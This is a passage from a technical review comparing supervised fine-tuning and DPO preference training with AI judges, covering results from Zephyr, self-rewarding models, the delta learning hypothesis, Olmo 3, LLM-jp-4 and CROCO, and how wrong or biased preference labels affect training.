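The student moves up 20 places but is still 20 places below the teacher. With a perfect reward function, halving beta would bring it level with the teacher, and an even smaller beta would move it past. But a learned reward is unreliable for actions that the student rarely tries, and only about 30 of the million choices in the pairs would be above action 80. A small beta also magnifies errors in the learned reward. If the reward for an action is too high by 0.1, its odds are 2.7 times too high at a beta of 0.1 and 148 times too high at 0.02. Sharma and colleagues give the same reason for not simply lowering beta.

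A better student would reverse the result. If its choices centred on action 65 and everything else stayed the same, the ideal model would average about 84, above the teacher. Only about 7% of the student's choices would be above action 80, but the pairs would contain enough of them to learn from. Imitation can at best bring the student level with the teacher on average, while preferences can take it further if it already sometimes does better than the teacher and the judge rates those choices higher.

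The bandit experiment compares average rewards, which one terrible answer can lower considerably. AlpacaEval uses a win rate, so a terrible answer counts as one loss, the same as an answer only slightly worse than its competitor. SFT's less consistent choices would therefore lower its score less on AlpacaEval than in the bandit.

The bandit explains only part of the experimental results. In the bandit, both actions in every pair came from the student, so the preference data contained almost nothing as good as the teacher's choices. That resembles the runs with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, where neither answer in a pair came from GPT-4. But when GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, every pair included a GPT-4 answer and DPO still added little, which a lack of good examples can't explain. DPO may have mainly taught the student to distinguish GPT-4's style from its own, much as FeedSum's cruder scores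 taught models to distinguish newer summarisers from older ones.

### Extra imitation of highly rated answers

Two groups had tried SFT on a judge's highest-rated answers before Sharma and colleagues published, and it failed both times. This method is an obvious alternative to DPO if copying is so effective.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (*Zephyr*, 2023) trained Mistral 7B into a chat model. They began with SFT on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then used UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by other models and scored by GPT-4. They compared one pass of SFT on the top-scored answers with one pass of DPO, which trained the model to prefer the top-scored answer to one of the other three, chosen at random. They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions marked out of 10, and on AlpacaEval, which again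 used text-davinci-003 as the opponent. GPT-4 graded both tests.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without any SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5 conversations | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on top-scored answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| The same, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues write that the extra SFT made no impact, but their own figures show that it made the model worse. The 7-point fall on AlpacaEval is well beyond the margin of error. DPO's gain on the same test was less than half a point, so most of its lead over the extra SFT there comes from the damage that the SFT did. DPO's gain on MT-Bench was clearer, and the final Zephyr model, which had three passes of DPO, reached 7.34 and 90.6%. (The model without any SFT never learned the format of a conversation. It answered and then carried on printing the markers that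 separate one speaker's turn from the next.)

Zephyr used the mismatch that Sharma and colleagues describe, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the judge. Its extra SFT doesn't contradict their argument, because GPT-4 selected the targets but didn't write them. GPT-4 could only choose among four answers from a mixed group of models, and the best of these may have been no better than the GPT-3.5 text that the model had already imitated. The relevant test would have been SFT on GPT-4's own answers, which Tunstall and colleagues did not try.

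In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write and judge the answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five three times to reduce noise. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

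Yuan and colleagues compared the resulting models with a baseline trained only on the human-written answers, and GPT-4 picked the winner or declared a tie. The model trained with DPO on 3,964 pairs won 49.2% of the comparisons and lost 14.5%. For the SFT alternative, they added 11,254 of the model's answers that had received a perfect score to the original training data. They tried different weights for the new examples but found none that helped. In the example they report, the SFT model won 29% and lost 30%.

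SFT had nearly three times as many examples as DPO had pairs, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. The SFT targets were the model's own answers, and as in VERI-DPO, a model has little to learn from imitating what it already tends to write. The judge was also better at ranking answers, which DPO relied on, than at picking out excellent ones, which the SFT filter relied on. On a separate set of human-ranked answers, it put pairs in the same order as people 78.7% of the time. Only 41.5% of the answers it scored as perfect were ones that people had ranked first, compared with about 35% for answers chosen at random.

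Some of DPO's apparent gain may be due to length, since the answers became about 40% longer after the first round. Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training, so the process relied partly on outside judgment. However, in their own blind ratings on 50 prompts, they found the DPO models better, as GPT-4 had. The gains were small in mathematics, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes weak mathematics as a general problem with methods of this kind.

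No stronger model wrote or labelled the training answers, so a gap between a weak teacher and a strong outside judge cannot account for these gains. The gains fit Sharma and colleagues' condition for preferences to work, that the student sometimes produces better answers than those it learned to imitate.

### Where the argument applies

Copying requires a stronger model and permission to train on its outputs. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. On permission, Sharma and colleagues note in the first version of their paper that they used the GPT-4 and Claude answers only for scientific evaluation, and that the Toyota Research Institute, where some of them worked, uses no data from OpenAI or Anthropic internally. Switching to preferences may not remove the need for permission, since GPT-4's verdicts are also outputs.

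A bigger worry about the evidence is that the evaluator may have favoured the SFT models because they had learned to write like it. Using the same model as judge and evaluator should have helped DPO, but in the runs that favoured SFT, GPT-4 also graded models that had learned to imitate GPT-4, and Claude graded models that had learned to imitate Claude. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 is known to favour models trained on its outputs, as well as long answers that may be wrong. The Claude runs used the same arrangement, so they could not rule out a bias towards the evaluator's own style. It would have been a better check to have Claude grade the models that imitated GPT-4, and GPT-4 grade those that imitated Claude.

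The experiments also used models that are now old. GPT-4 was far ahead of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B in early 2024, and the bandit shows why a gap of that size favours imitation. As the gap narrows, the student's own answers more often match the teacher's, so preference training has more good answers to reinforce. The 2024 experiments did not test a newer way of using AI judgments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a shift from simple preference labels to rewards based on written criteria, which extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program cannot check.

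Even a much stronger teacher may write text that doesn't suit the task. *Relevance to Utility* (2025) trains a small model to rewrite documents so that another model can answer questions from them. The small model first imitates a teacher's rewrites, and DPO then trains it to favour sets of rewrites that lead to correct answers. The researchers added DPO because a rewrite that a large model rates highly may not be the most useful one for a smaller model to read. The preference labels come from the final answers and contain information that the teacher's text does not. This suggests a broader version of Sharma and colleagues' hypothesis, in which preferences help when they convey something the imitated text has not taught, for example when the judge is stronger than the teacher.

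The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small model, reaches a similar view from experience, finding that preferences helped most on tasks where it is easier to tell good answers from bad than to list what a good answer must contain. One such task is creative writing, which has no single best answer to imitate. Another is keeping to a requested length, which is easier to teach with examples of both success and failure. For safety, the model's developers considered using refusals written by people as the chosen answers, but decided to train on refusals that their own SFT model wrote when given special instructions.

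Like DPO, reinforcement learning has outperformed imitation. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), SFT on examples of corrected and retracted statements improved Google's Gemma-3-12B, but less than reinforcement learning did. The SFT result is only weak evidence against imitation, because it comes from a single run and the model often produced gibberish at one of the learning rates.

Sharma and colleagues limit their argument to AI feedback and accept that preference training usually beats SFT when people supply both the answers and the preferences. In their view, writing a detailed answer is hard, and the people hired to do it may lack the time, motivation or knowledge, but they can still recognise a detailed answer and prefer it. Human preferences may therefore reflect a higher standard than human-written answers, whereas GPT-4 writes a long, careful answer whenever asked.

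### A test with human experts

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the people writing the answers had both the knowledge and the time. Seven specialists in Islamic ethics, theology and law spent about a year collecting questions that language models answered badly by the standards of those traditions. They produced 2,782 answers for SFT, most of which they wrote or edited themselves. They also produced 5,386 preference pairs, typically by pairing one of these approved answers with one they had rejected. No AI judge labelled the pairs. A Gemma model scored the general quality of the approved answers, but only to flag some for another human review.

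The researchers added this material to an existing training procedure for a small Arabic-English model with four billion weights. One version received only the new SFT answers, and another also received the new preference pairs. Three senior experts then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Comparison | First model preferred | Second model preferred | Tie | Both failed |
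|---|---|---|---|---|
| New SFT data vs baseline | 51.3% | 14.4% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| New SFT data and pairs vs baseline | 45.8% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| New SFT data and pairs vs new SFT data only | 28.0% | 20.9% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The SFT answers had a large effect, although they made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data. Adding the pairs improved the result by a further 7 points in the direct comparison, but this was not statistically significant ($p = 0.166$). The model trained with the pairs won slightly less often against the baseline than the model trained without them. Both models' answers averaged about 340 words, so length can't explain the small difference between them. It may explain some of their lead over the baseline, whose answers averaged 152 words.

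Sencar and colleagues call the model without the new pairs "SFT-Only", which is misleading here because, like the baseline, it went through a full round of DPO on roughly 190,000 general preference pairs. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding a few thousand specialised pairs to a DPO stage that every model received, rather than comparing SFT with DPO.

Its result is still what we would expect from Sharma and colleagues' argument. The same experts set the standard for both the SFT answers and the preferences, and an expert had written the chosen answer in 91% of the pairs. The SFT data probably already contained most of what the pairs could teach. If so, the important distinction may be between careful and careless demonstrations rather than between human and AI feedback.

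However, the test was too imprecise to show that the pairs were useless, and it could easily have missed a modest benefit. When the three experts compared the two models trained on the new data, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and on a quarter of the questions they gave three different verdicts.

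## Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Copying GPT-4 helped Sharma and colleagues' student models because GPT-4 wrote much better answers than they did. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can still improve when no better answers are available, by training on pairs in which neither answer is better than its own but one is better than the other. The delta is the difference in quality between the two.

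The hypothesis requires a chosen answer that is no better than what the model already produces, so that SFT on it has no effect at best and otherwise does harm. But preference optimisation on the same pair must make the model better than the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues claim only that such pairs exist, which a few good examples could establish. The size and frequency of the gain matter more to a developer.

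### Tests with weak answers

Geng and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, whose answers GPT-4 had scored. They removed every answer from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote. The best remaining model was rated 1091, against 1103 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1176 for Llama-3.1-8B.

In another experiment, they collected answers to 50,000 prompts from these two Llama models and trained the larger one to prefer its own answers to the smaller one's. This guarantees the first condition, because the chosen answers are exactly as good as what the model already writes. The table gives averages over eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and following instructions.

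| Model and pairs | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, weaker models' answers | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weaker models' answers | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

In the second row, DPO finished 8.4 points ahead of SFT but improved the model by only 0.6. SFT caused the rest of the gap by making the model worse, cutting its instruction-following score from 78.2 to 59.9. Zephyr's extra round of SFT did similar harm.

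The gain in the last row is smaller still, though seven of the eight scores rose. When Geng and colleagues reversed these pairs, so that the 8B model learned to prefer the 3B model's answers, its average fell to 63.2. The improvement therefore depended on which answer was preferred and did not come from DPO training alone.

A more artificial test, which defined an answer's quality as the number of bold headings in it, gave far larger effects. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for some. Geng and colleagues had the same model write answers with exact numbers of headings, checked the counts automatically, and trained it on about 16,000 examples.

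| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three headings pulled the model down towards three, while DPO took it from about six to 81 without ever showing it an answer with more than three. This meets both conditions of the hypothesis. (SFT on nine headings overshot as well, which imitation alone doesn't explain.)

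The result of 81 also shows how preference optimisation can go wrong. In one example, a question about graph theory, the trained model put nearly every word of its answer in bold. The pairs taught it that more headings are better, but not how many are too many. The DPO loss leads to this kind of extrapolation, which here went far enough to make the answer useless. Counting headings makes the problem obvious, but a model could overdo a confident tone or caveats in the same way, and a judge that favours the trait would keep rewarding it.

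### Matching a recipe that used GPT-4o

Tülu 3 is an openly documented training recipe for Llama models. For its DPO stage, its developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts from a range of strong models, some with 70 billion weights or more, and had GPT-4o score them. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to write all the chosen answers and the 1.5B version to write all the rejected ones. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. Generating the answers took about 6% as much computation as generating Tülu 3's.

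| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

So two small models provided training data as useful as the original recipe's, at least on these 11 tests. The approach also matched the original preference data (55.0 against 54.8) for OLMo 2, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3.

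"Weak" only partly describes Qwen 3B. It was level with the Tülu model on average, but it was better at coding and scored 63.1 on a hard mathematics test where the Tülu model scored 31.2. On those subjects, the chosen answers were good enough to copy. The Qwen 1.5B row is better evidence that a model can learn from weaker answers. Qwen 1.5B got 66.2% of school-level maths problems right, compared with the Tülu model's 76.0%, and training on its answers still raised the Tülu model to 79.8%.

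An AI judge added little to the simple rule of preferring the larger model's answer. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, it agreed with the rule 80.5% of the time. DPO training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the rule's labels. GPT-4o's labels also led to answers about 200 characters longer, which lowered the score on a test that corrects for length, but they gave a better truthfulness score, 62.4 compared with 57.7.

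The rule failed on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Qwen 3B resists them less well than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 to 71.1. DPO on pairs of their answers lowered the Tülu model's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7, while the original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it only to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that resistance fell further because the preferred answers came from the less resistant Qwen model. Pairs whose preferred answer is better overall can still make a model worse on a particular trait, and this applies equally when a judge has ranked the answers by overall quality.

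### How good the chosen answer must be, and how large the gap

To separate these two factors, Geng and colleagues used seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They paired each model with every smaller one, which gave 21 sets of preference data. They also had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

DPO worked better as the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers grew, up to about 0.55 points. Wider gaps brought no further gain. The pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models and the original Tülu 3 pairs both had gaps wider than this, which may be why training on either set gave similar results, even though GPT-4o gave Tülu 3's chosen answers a higher average score (4.44 against 3.98).

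The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, though less. Answers from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the Tülu model, gave a smaller improvement than the gap would predict. Once the writer of the chosen answers was about as good as the student, stronger writers added little. Geng and colleagues used each writer's best result among the available partners. This should have favoured stronger writers, since the 72B model had six possible partners and the 1.5B model only one, so the levelling off is more convincing.

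SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more as that model got stronger. Even so, SFT on the 72B model's answers improved the Tülu model less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model did.

Two of the 21 sets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected answers both became less probable during training, which is the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected answers are far better than the student's own, because DPO then teaches the student to avoid good answers. A rule based only on the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers would not account for this.

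### A proof for a simpler model

Geng and colleagues also proved that learning from two weak teachers can work in logistic regression, a simple method for answering yes-or-no questions. Each question is a list of $d$ random numbers. A model is an arrow (a vector) in $d$ dimensions, and it answers yes to questions on the side its arrow points to. One arrow, $\theta^*$, always gives the correct answer. The error rate of any other model is its angle from $\theta^*$ divided by 180 degrees, so a model that is 80% accurate is 36 degrees off.

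A better teacher $\theta_c$ and a worse teacher $\theta_r$ both answer each question, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's answer $y_c$ to the worse teacher's answer $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

This is simpler than the DPO loss, with no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the student learns. When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, each training step moves the student's arrow in the direction

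$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The better teacher's arrow points more towards $\theta^*$ than the worse one's does. The difference $v$ therefore points partly towards $\theta^*$, however bad both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors, and training helps at first only if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, respectively. $e$ measures how far the errors in $v$ line up with the student's errors. In many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $e$ is usually close to zero. If the student is 80% accurate, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and there are more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs can improve the student.

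The proof assumes that the questions follow a bell curve in every dimension, that a perfect model exists, that the teachers' errors are random and that training stops in time. It guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. In this example, if all three models' errors are perpendicular, the student's accuracy can rise from 80% to at most 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along $v$ and its accuracy falls to 57%, below that of both teachers.

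A student would do much better with teachers that make similar mistakes, because the subtraction removes most of the error they share. If both teachers' errors point in the same direction and the worse teacher is further off, the best possible student reaches 87%. Two sizes of the same language model may be closer to this case, which would help explain why pairs from one family work so well. Nobody has measured whether their errors cancel this way.

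### Olmo 3's preference data

Ettinger and colleagues used this idea to train Olmo 3, a full-scale model. For its reasoning version, they made the pairs from answers to 200,000 prompts by a large model, Qwen3 32B, and a small one, Qwen3 0.6B. They removed unsuitable chosen answers but left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that a wrong answer might provide a useful contrast. The table gives the results of their same-pairs comparison, which started from a development model with seven billion weights. The average covers ten tests.

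| Model | Average | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 before this stage | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After SFT on chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

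SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, and on IFEval it did slightly worse than SFT. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each, so DPO did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. After a round of reinforcement learning, the DPO model scored 74.1, compared with 71.9 for a model that had skipped DPO, though these scores come from single runs.

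This result is stranger than the ones with weak answers, because the source of the chosen answers was 13 points better than the student. Imitating it should have helped, according to Geng and colleagues' findings. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the Qwen answers were weaker than the text the student had already imitated, more than two million examples, many with reasoning written by larger models. If so, a source's test scores are a poor guide to whether copying it will help, because that also depends on what the student has already copied.

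### Choosing pairs with a judge

Ettinger and colleagues needed more than one attempt to build the judged pairs for the other version of Olmo 3, which answers without long reasoning. At first they only updated an older procedure, replacing the judge GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers. The resulting data were no better than the old OLMo 2 data, and in some attempts worse, probably because the new models all wrote good answers and the judge had little difference in quality to detect.

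They fixed this by making the rejected answers worse. Every set of candidates included answers from weaker models, and the lowest-scoring candidate became the rejected answer. Training on the new pairs clearly worked better than training on the OLMo 2 data, and combining them with pairs from the large and small Qwen models worked better than using either kind alone. Adding more prompts on a subject didn't reliably improve scores on that subject. Extra coding prompts, for instance, lowered the coding scores, presumably because the two answers in each pair didn't differ in ways that mattered for code.

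Pairs of answers that differ more in quality often also differ more in length, since both judges and bigger models tend to favour long answers. For conversational prompts, Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but gave a better model after the final round of reinforcement learning.

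Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a procedure that relies on a judge throughout. LLM-jp-4 is a family of open Japanese models, and its developers build each preference pair in four steps:

1. The model, after its SFT stage, writes four answers to a prompt.
2. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scores each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 for safety on prompts about risky subjects.
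3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.
4. A helpfulness pair stays in the data only if the best score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2. A safety pair needs a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. In both cases, neither final answer may be more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

This left about 155,000 pairs for the model with eight billion weights and 144,000 for the one with 32 billion. Training made two passes over each set of pairs, with a beta of 0.5. The thresholds require a large enough gap between the two answers and a chosen answer of reasonable quality, the same two concerns as in Geng and colleagues' analysis. They also discard prompts on which all four answers are equally good, so the model gets no further training on what it already does consistently well.

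Liu and colleagues avoided proprietary judges because the providers' terms could restrict how they released the finished models. They report no scores from before the DPO stage, so their work documents current practice but does not show that the pairs helped.

### The model's own answers or another model's

LLM-jp-4's pairs are on-policy, at least when training begins, so the rejected answers contain mistakes the model itself makes. Olmo 3's pairs come from other models, and an answer from a much smaller model may contain errors the student would never produce.

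Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tested self-generated pairs in seven European languages, using aya-3B (three billion weights) and EuroLLM-9B (nine billion). Each model wrote 64 answers per prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. One version used the top-scoring answer as an SFT target, and another used it as the chosen answer in a DPO pair. They also tried SFT on the answers that came with the prompts, which they had translated from English. They trained each model on one language at a time. The table gives the change from the starting model on tests with fixed answers, averaged over the seven languages.

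| Training | aya-3B | EuroLLM-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the supplied answers | −4.9 | −3.1 |
| SFT on its own best answer of 64 | −6.1 | −0.8 |
| DPO on its own answers | 0.0 | +0.7 |

DPO's advantage here is mostly that it did no harm. By one AI judge's ratings, it did improve both models on open-ended prompts, winning 54% to 66% of comparisons with the starting model in every language. A second judge's ratings showed smaller gains and favoured the original aya-3B in Danish and English. This comparison did not include the SFT models.

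The losses from SFT are suspiciously large for a model imitating its own best answers, since best-of-n selection shifts a model's output distribution only a limited amount. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO, which may account for some of the damage. They also sampled aya-3B's answers at a very low temperature, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, so the best of 64 may have been hardly better than the rest.

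Unlike Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4, they reject the answer whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average, following earlier work that found this better than rejecting the lowest-scoring one. If scores follow a bell curve, only one or two of the 64 answers would score lower, so the rule mainly avoids unusually bad answers. The worst of four answers, as in LLM-jp-4, is typically only about one standard deviation below average. Rejecting the lowest of four can therefore give a milder contrast than this rule, even though this rule is designed to avoid the lowest score.

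Zhang and colleagues found that using another model's answers reduced DPO's benefit, which they describe as in line with earlier work by Tajwar and colleagues (2024), and they conclude that the gains require on-policy data. That is too strong as a general rule, because the Tülu model and Olmo 3 both improved when trained on pairs that other models had written. The model's own answers may well be the better choice when they vary enough in quality, but when they don't, a weaker model is an easy source of contrast. The answers also don't need to be completely up to date, since generating new ones during training worked no better than using a fixed set in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

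### When there is still something to copy

This is all consistent with the finding that imitating a strong teacher can be enough. Geng and colleagues' SFT runs support that finding, since the Tülu model improved by copying stronger models. It improved less than it did with DPO, but it had already been trained to imitate answers from people and from GPT-4o. The students in Sharma and colleagues' experiments started with much more to learn from GPT-4's text.

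Sharma and colleagues found that training on preferences added little or nothing once a student had imitated a strong teacher, whereas Olmo 3 gained 2.6 points. Tuning might explain the difference, because Sharma and colleagues trained every DPO model with the same settings, while Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and amounts of data for Olmo 3. The kind of test doesn't explain it, because DPO also raised the finished 7B reasoning model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 43.9 to 50.6.

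LLM-jp-4 would be a good test case. The model that judged its preference pairs, gpt-oss-120b, had also written most of the answers for its SFT stage, so teacher and judge were equally strong. Unlike in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, both answers in each pair came from the student, so the judge could not choose between them just by recognising its own writing. Scores from before and after DPO would show whether the student learned anything from the judge's verdicts that it had not learned from the SFT answers.

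## Wrong labels

The kind of mistake a judge makes can matter more than the number of mistakes. With enough data, random mistakes weaken the effect of both SFT and DPO but don't reverse it, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. A consistent bias can lead DPO to favour a worse answer even when fewer labels are wrong, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

### How judges go wrong

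The simplest error is flip noise, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers at random, regardless of content. A bug in the program that reads the judge's replies could cause it. Judges themselves seldom err so evenly and are more likely to be wrong about close pairs, where both answers are about equally good and a small change in the instructions can change the verdict. They can also have a systematic bias towards long answers, the answer they read first or writing that resembles their own.

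Position bias is the easiest of these to deal with. If a developer shuffles the order of the answers, a judge that favours the first one no longer favours any particular kind of answer, and its mistakes act like flip noise on close pairs. Lee and colleagues went further and ran every pair in both orders. Shuffling has no effect on a bias towards length or style. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's labels led to longer answers.

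People make mistakes too, so how often a judge disagrees with them can differ from its error rate. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share of wrong labels in real preference data at 20% to 40%, citing a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler. If a quarter of the human labels were wrong, a perfect judge would agree with only 75% of them, which is less than the 78% agreement reached by the large judge in Lee and colleagues' study.

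Agreement between AI and human labels can also be far lower. In one experiment from 2025, two Llama 3.1 models relabelled up to 5,000 pairs that people had compared for harmlessness, and reversed 52% to 54% of the human labels. The larger model, with 70 billion weights, reversed slightly more than the one with eight billion. A small model trained with DPO on 5,000 of these AI labels ranked 48% to 49% of new pairs as people had, compared with 65% after training on the human labels.

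Random labelling would have reversed half the labels, so the judges' verdicts on this task contained almost no information about what people preferred. But the researchers seem to have based the verdicts on which answer each judge assigned a higher probability, without asking which was less harmful. A model can easily assign a higher probability to a harmful answer than to a refusal. The experiment therefore shows that a badly designed judge can be useless and that developers should check a sample of its labels before training on them, but not that AI judges in general reverse half of human preferences.

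### Random flips and bias in the three-summary example

Suppose a random 20% of the labels are wrong in the earlier example, where a model can write only summaries A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. SFT then imitates a mixture of 80% truly chosen and 20% truly rejected summaries. Let $p$ be the starting model's distribution and $q$ the distribution of correctly chosen summaries. Both summaries in a pair come from the starting model, so the rejected ones follow $2p - q$. With a flip rate of $e$, the ideal SFT model is

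$$(1-e)\,q + e\,(2p - q) = p + (1-2e)(q - p)$$

If a fraction $e$ of the labels are flipped, the shift from SFT shrinks to $1-2e$ times its original size. When 20% are flipped, the shift is 60% as large, so the probability of A rises from 0.20 to about 0.26 instead of 0.29.

For DPO, flips change how often one summary appears to beat another. If A really beats B with probability $P$, the labels show it winning with probability $e + (1-2e)P$, which is 64% instead of 73%. The ideal gap between the two implicit rewards is the log-odds of that percentage, as Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show for the general case in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. The log-odds of A over B and of B over C each shrink from 1.00 to about 0.57, and those of A over C from 2.00 to about 0.99. The order is unchanged. (The new figures don't quite fit together, since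 0.57 and 0.57 add up to 1.14 and not 0.99. No set of rewards matches all three, so DPO settles on a compromise with gaps of about 0.53 and 0.54.)

A systematic bias has a different effect. Suppose the judge overrates B, the longest summary, by 2 points because of its length. The table compares the ideal models under both kinds of error, with win rates calculated from the correct rewards.

| Labels | Training | A | B | C | Win rate over the starting model |
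|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | Chosen-only SFT | 0.292 | 0.523 | 0.185 | 54% |
| No added errors | DPO, beta 1 | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 60% |
| No added errors | DPO, beta 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 73% |
| 20% flipped | Chosen-only SFT | 0.255 | 0.514 | 0.231 | 53% |
| 20% flipped | DPO, beta 1 | 0.335 | 0.493 | 0.172 | 56% |
| 20% flipped | DPO, beta 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 73% |
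| B overrated by 2 | Chosen-only SFT | 0.199 | 0.682 | 0.119 | 54% |
| B overrated by 2 | DPO, beta 1 | 0.125 | 0.850 | 0.025 | 54% |
| B overrated by 2 | DPO, beta 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 52% |

The biased judge gets fewer labels wrong than the one with random flips. Among pairs of different summaries, it prefers the worse one 28% of the time, compared with 34% with the flips. Yet the flips barely hurt DPO at a beta of 0.1, while the bias makes the trained model stop producing the best summary altogether. Random flips partly cancel out, whereas biased labels all push the model in the same direction.

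Errors on close pairs are the mildest kind in this example. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a judge will be inconsistent when two answers are similar, and DPO treats that inconsistency as a sign of a small difference in reward. This fails when an AI judge always gives the same verdict on a close pair, because a slight preference then looks certain. Recording the probability of each verdict, as Lee and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

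Wrong labels can also do only limited harm to SFT, which at worst imitates the rejected answers. If every label were wrong, the ideal SFT model would write C about 42% of the time, up from 30%, while DPO at a beta of 0.1 would write it nearly always. This limit protects SFT well when the model wrote the rejected answers itself. It protects much less with pairs like Olmo 3's, where a flipped label would make SFT imitate an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights.

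### What changes with limited data

These results assume that the judge labels each pair of answers many times, so that the wrong verdicts average out. Real data usually contain one verdict per pair. Wrong verdicts can then average out only if the model learns general patterns from many pairs, but a large model can instead memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

Wrong labels are particularly influential in DPO because it gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks differently from the label. If the model has correctly learned a reward gap of 3 for a certain kind of pair, a correct label has a weight of 0.05, while a flipped one has a weight of 0.95. If 20% of the labels are wrong, their total weight is about five times that of the correct 80%. The two totals balance at a gap of $\log 4$ (about 1.39), where the model is 80% confident in the better answer.

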